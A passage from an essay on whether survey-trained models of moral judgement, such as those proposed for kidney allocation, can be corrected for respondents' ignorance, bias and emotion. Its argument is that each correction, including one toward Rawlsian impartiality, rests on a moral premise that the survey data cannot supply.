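Ignorance is the easiest of these to correct. Researchers could give the relevant facts to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and compare the two groups' answers. Random assignment matters because people who already know a lot about kidney disease may also differ from others in age, education or personal experience. A model that predicted the answers of knowledgeable people would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of knowledge. Researchers would still have to choose which facts to include,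 and their choice can favour one side.

Bias is more difficult, because removing it requires a decision about what should not count. In an invented example, a respondent is choosing between patient A, who is younger, and patient B, who drinks less. A logistic choice model gives A 1.2 points for age and B 1.5 points for drinking less:

| What the researchers treat as bias | A's total minus B's | Predicted chance of choosing A |
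|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3 | 43% |
| Attention to drinking | 1.2 | 77% |
| Attention to age | −1.5 | 18% |

All three predictions come from the same survey answers. The corrected judgement depends on whether favouring the young or penalising heavy drinkers is a prejudice, which is the moral question the survey was supposed to help answer.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can answer that respondents should make this decision themselves. If someone says that race should never affect who gets a kidney but chooses white patients more often, removing the effect of race applies that person's own standard. The Moral Machine's sliders provided similar evidence about social status. In such cases, correction improves on the raw answers without adding much of the designer's own moral judgement.

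A model that follows respondents' own standards keeps the prejudices they endorse. For example, a respondent might sincerely believe that Roma patients deserve less help, and say so even after learning all the facts. Requiring the model to be impartial between ethnic groups would remove this prejudice by applying a standard that the respondent rejects. This is morally better, but its justification comes from an argument for equal treatment and not from the survey.

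"Excessive" emotion raises the same difficulty. Disgust might distort someone's verdict on eating a dead pet, while anger at cruelty might help a person notice what is wrong. Researchers can't decide which emotions to remove without some view of when an emotion is appropriate.

Rawls's conditions also contain a moral assumption. A competent judge must give every interest the same care as if it were the judge's own, which is close to a principle of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* notes that David Hume used an impartial point of view mainly to explain why people agree in their moral judgements, while later philosophers used similar viewpoints to justify moral rules. Using impartiality to justify rules requires a reason to give impartial judgements more authority, and a model of what people say can't provide one.

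Researchers also cannot directly check a prediction about an ideal judge, because no perfectly informed, rational and impartial person exists to provide held-out answers. They can test parts of the prediction by informing respondents, letting them hear opposing arguments and asking again a few weeks later. Answers that change as the model predicted would support its correction for ignorance or haste. If respondents remain divided over whether heavy drinking should count against a patient, even with better information, the hospital will still need a reason for choosing one side.
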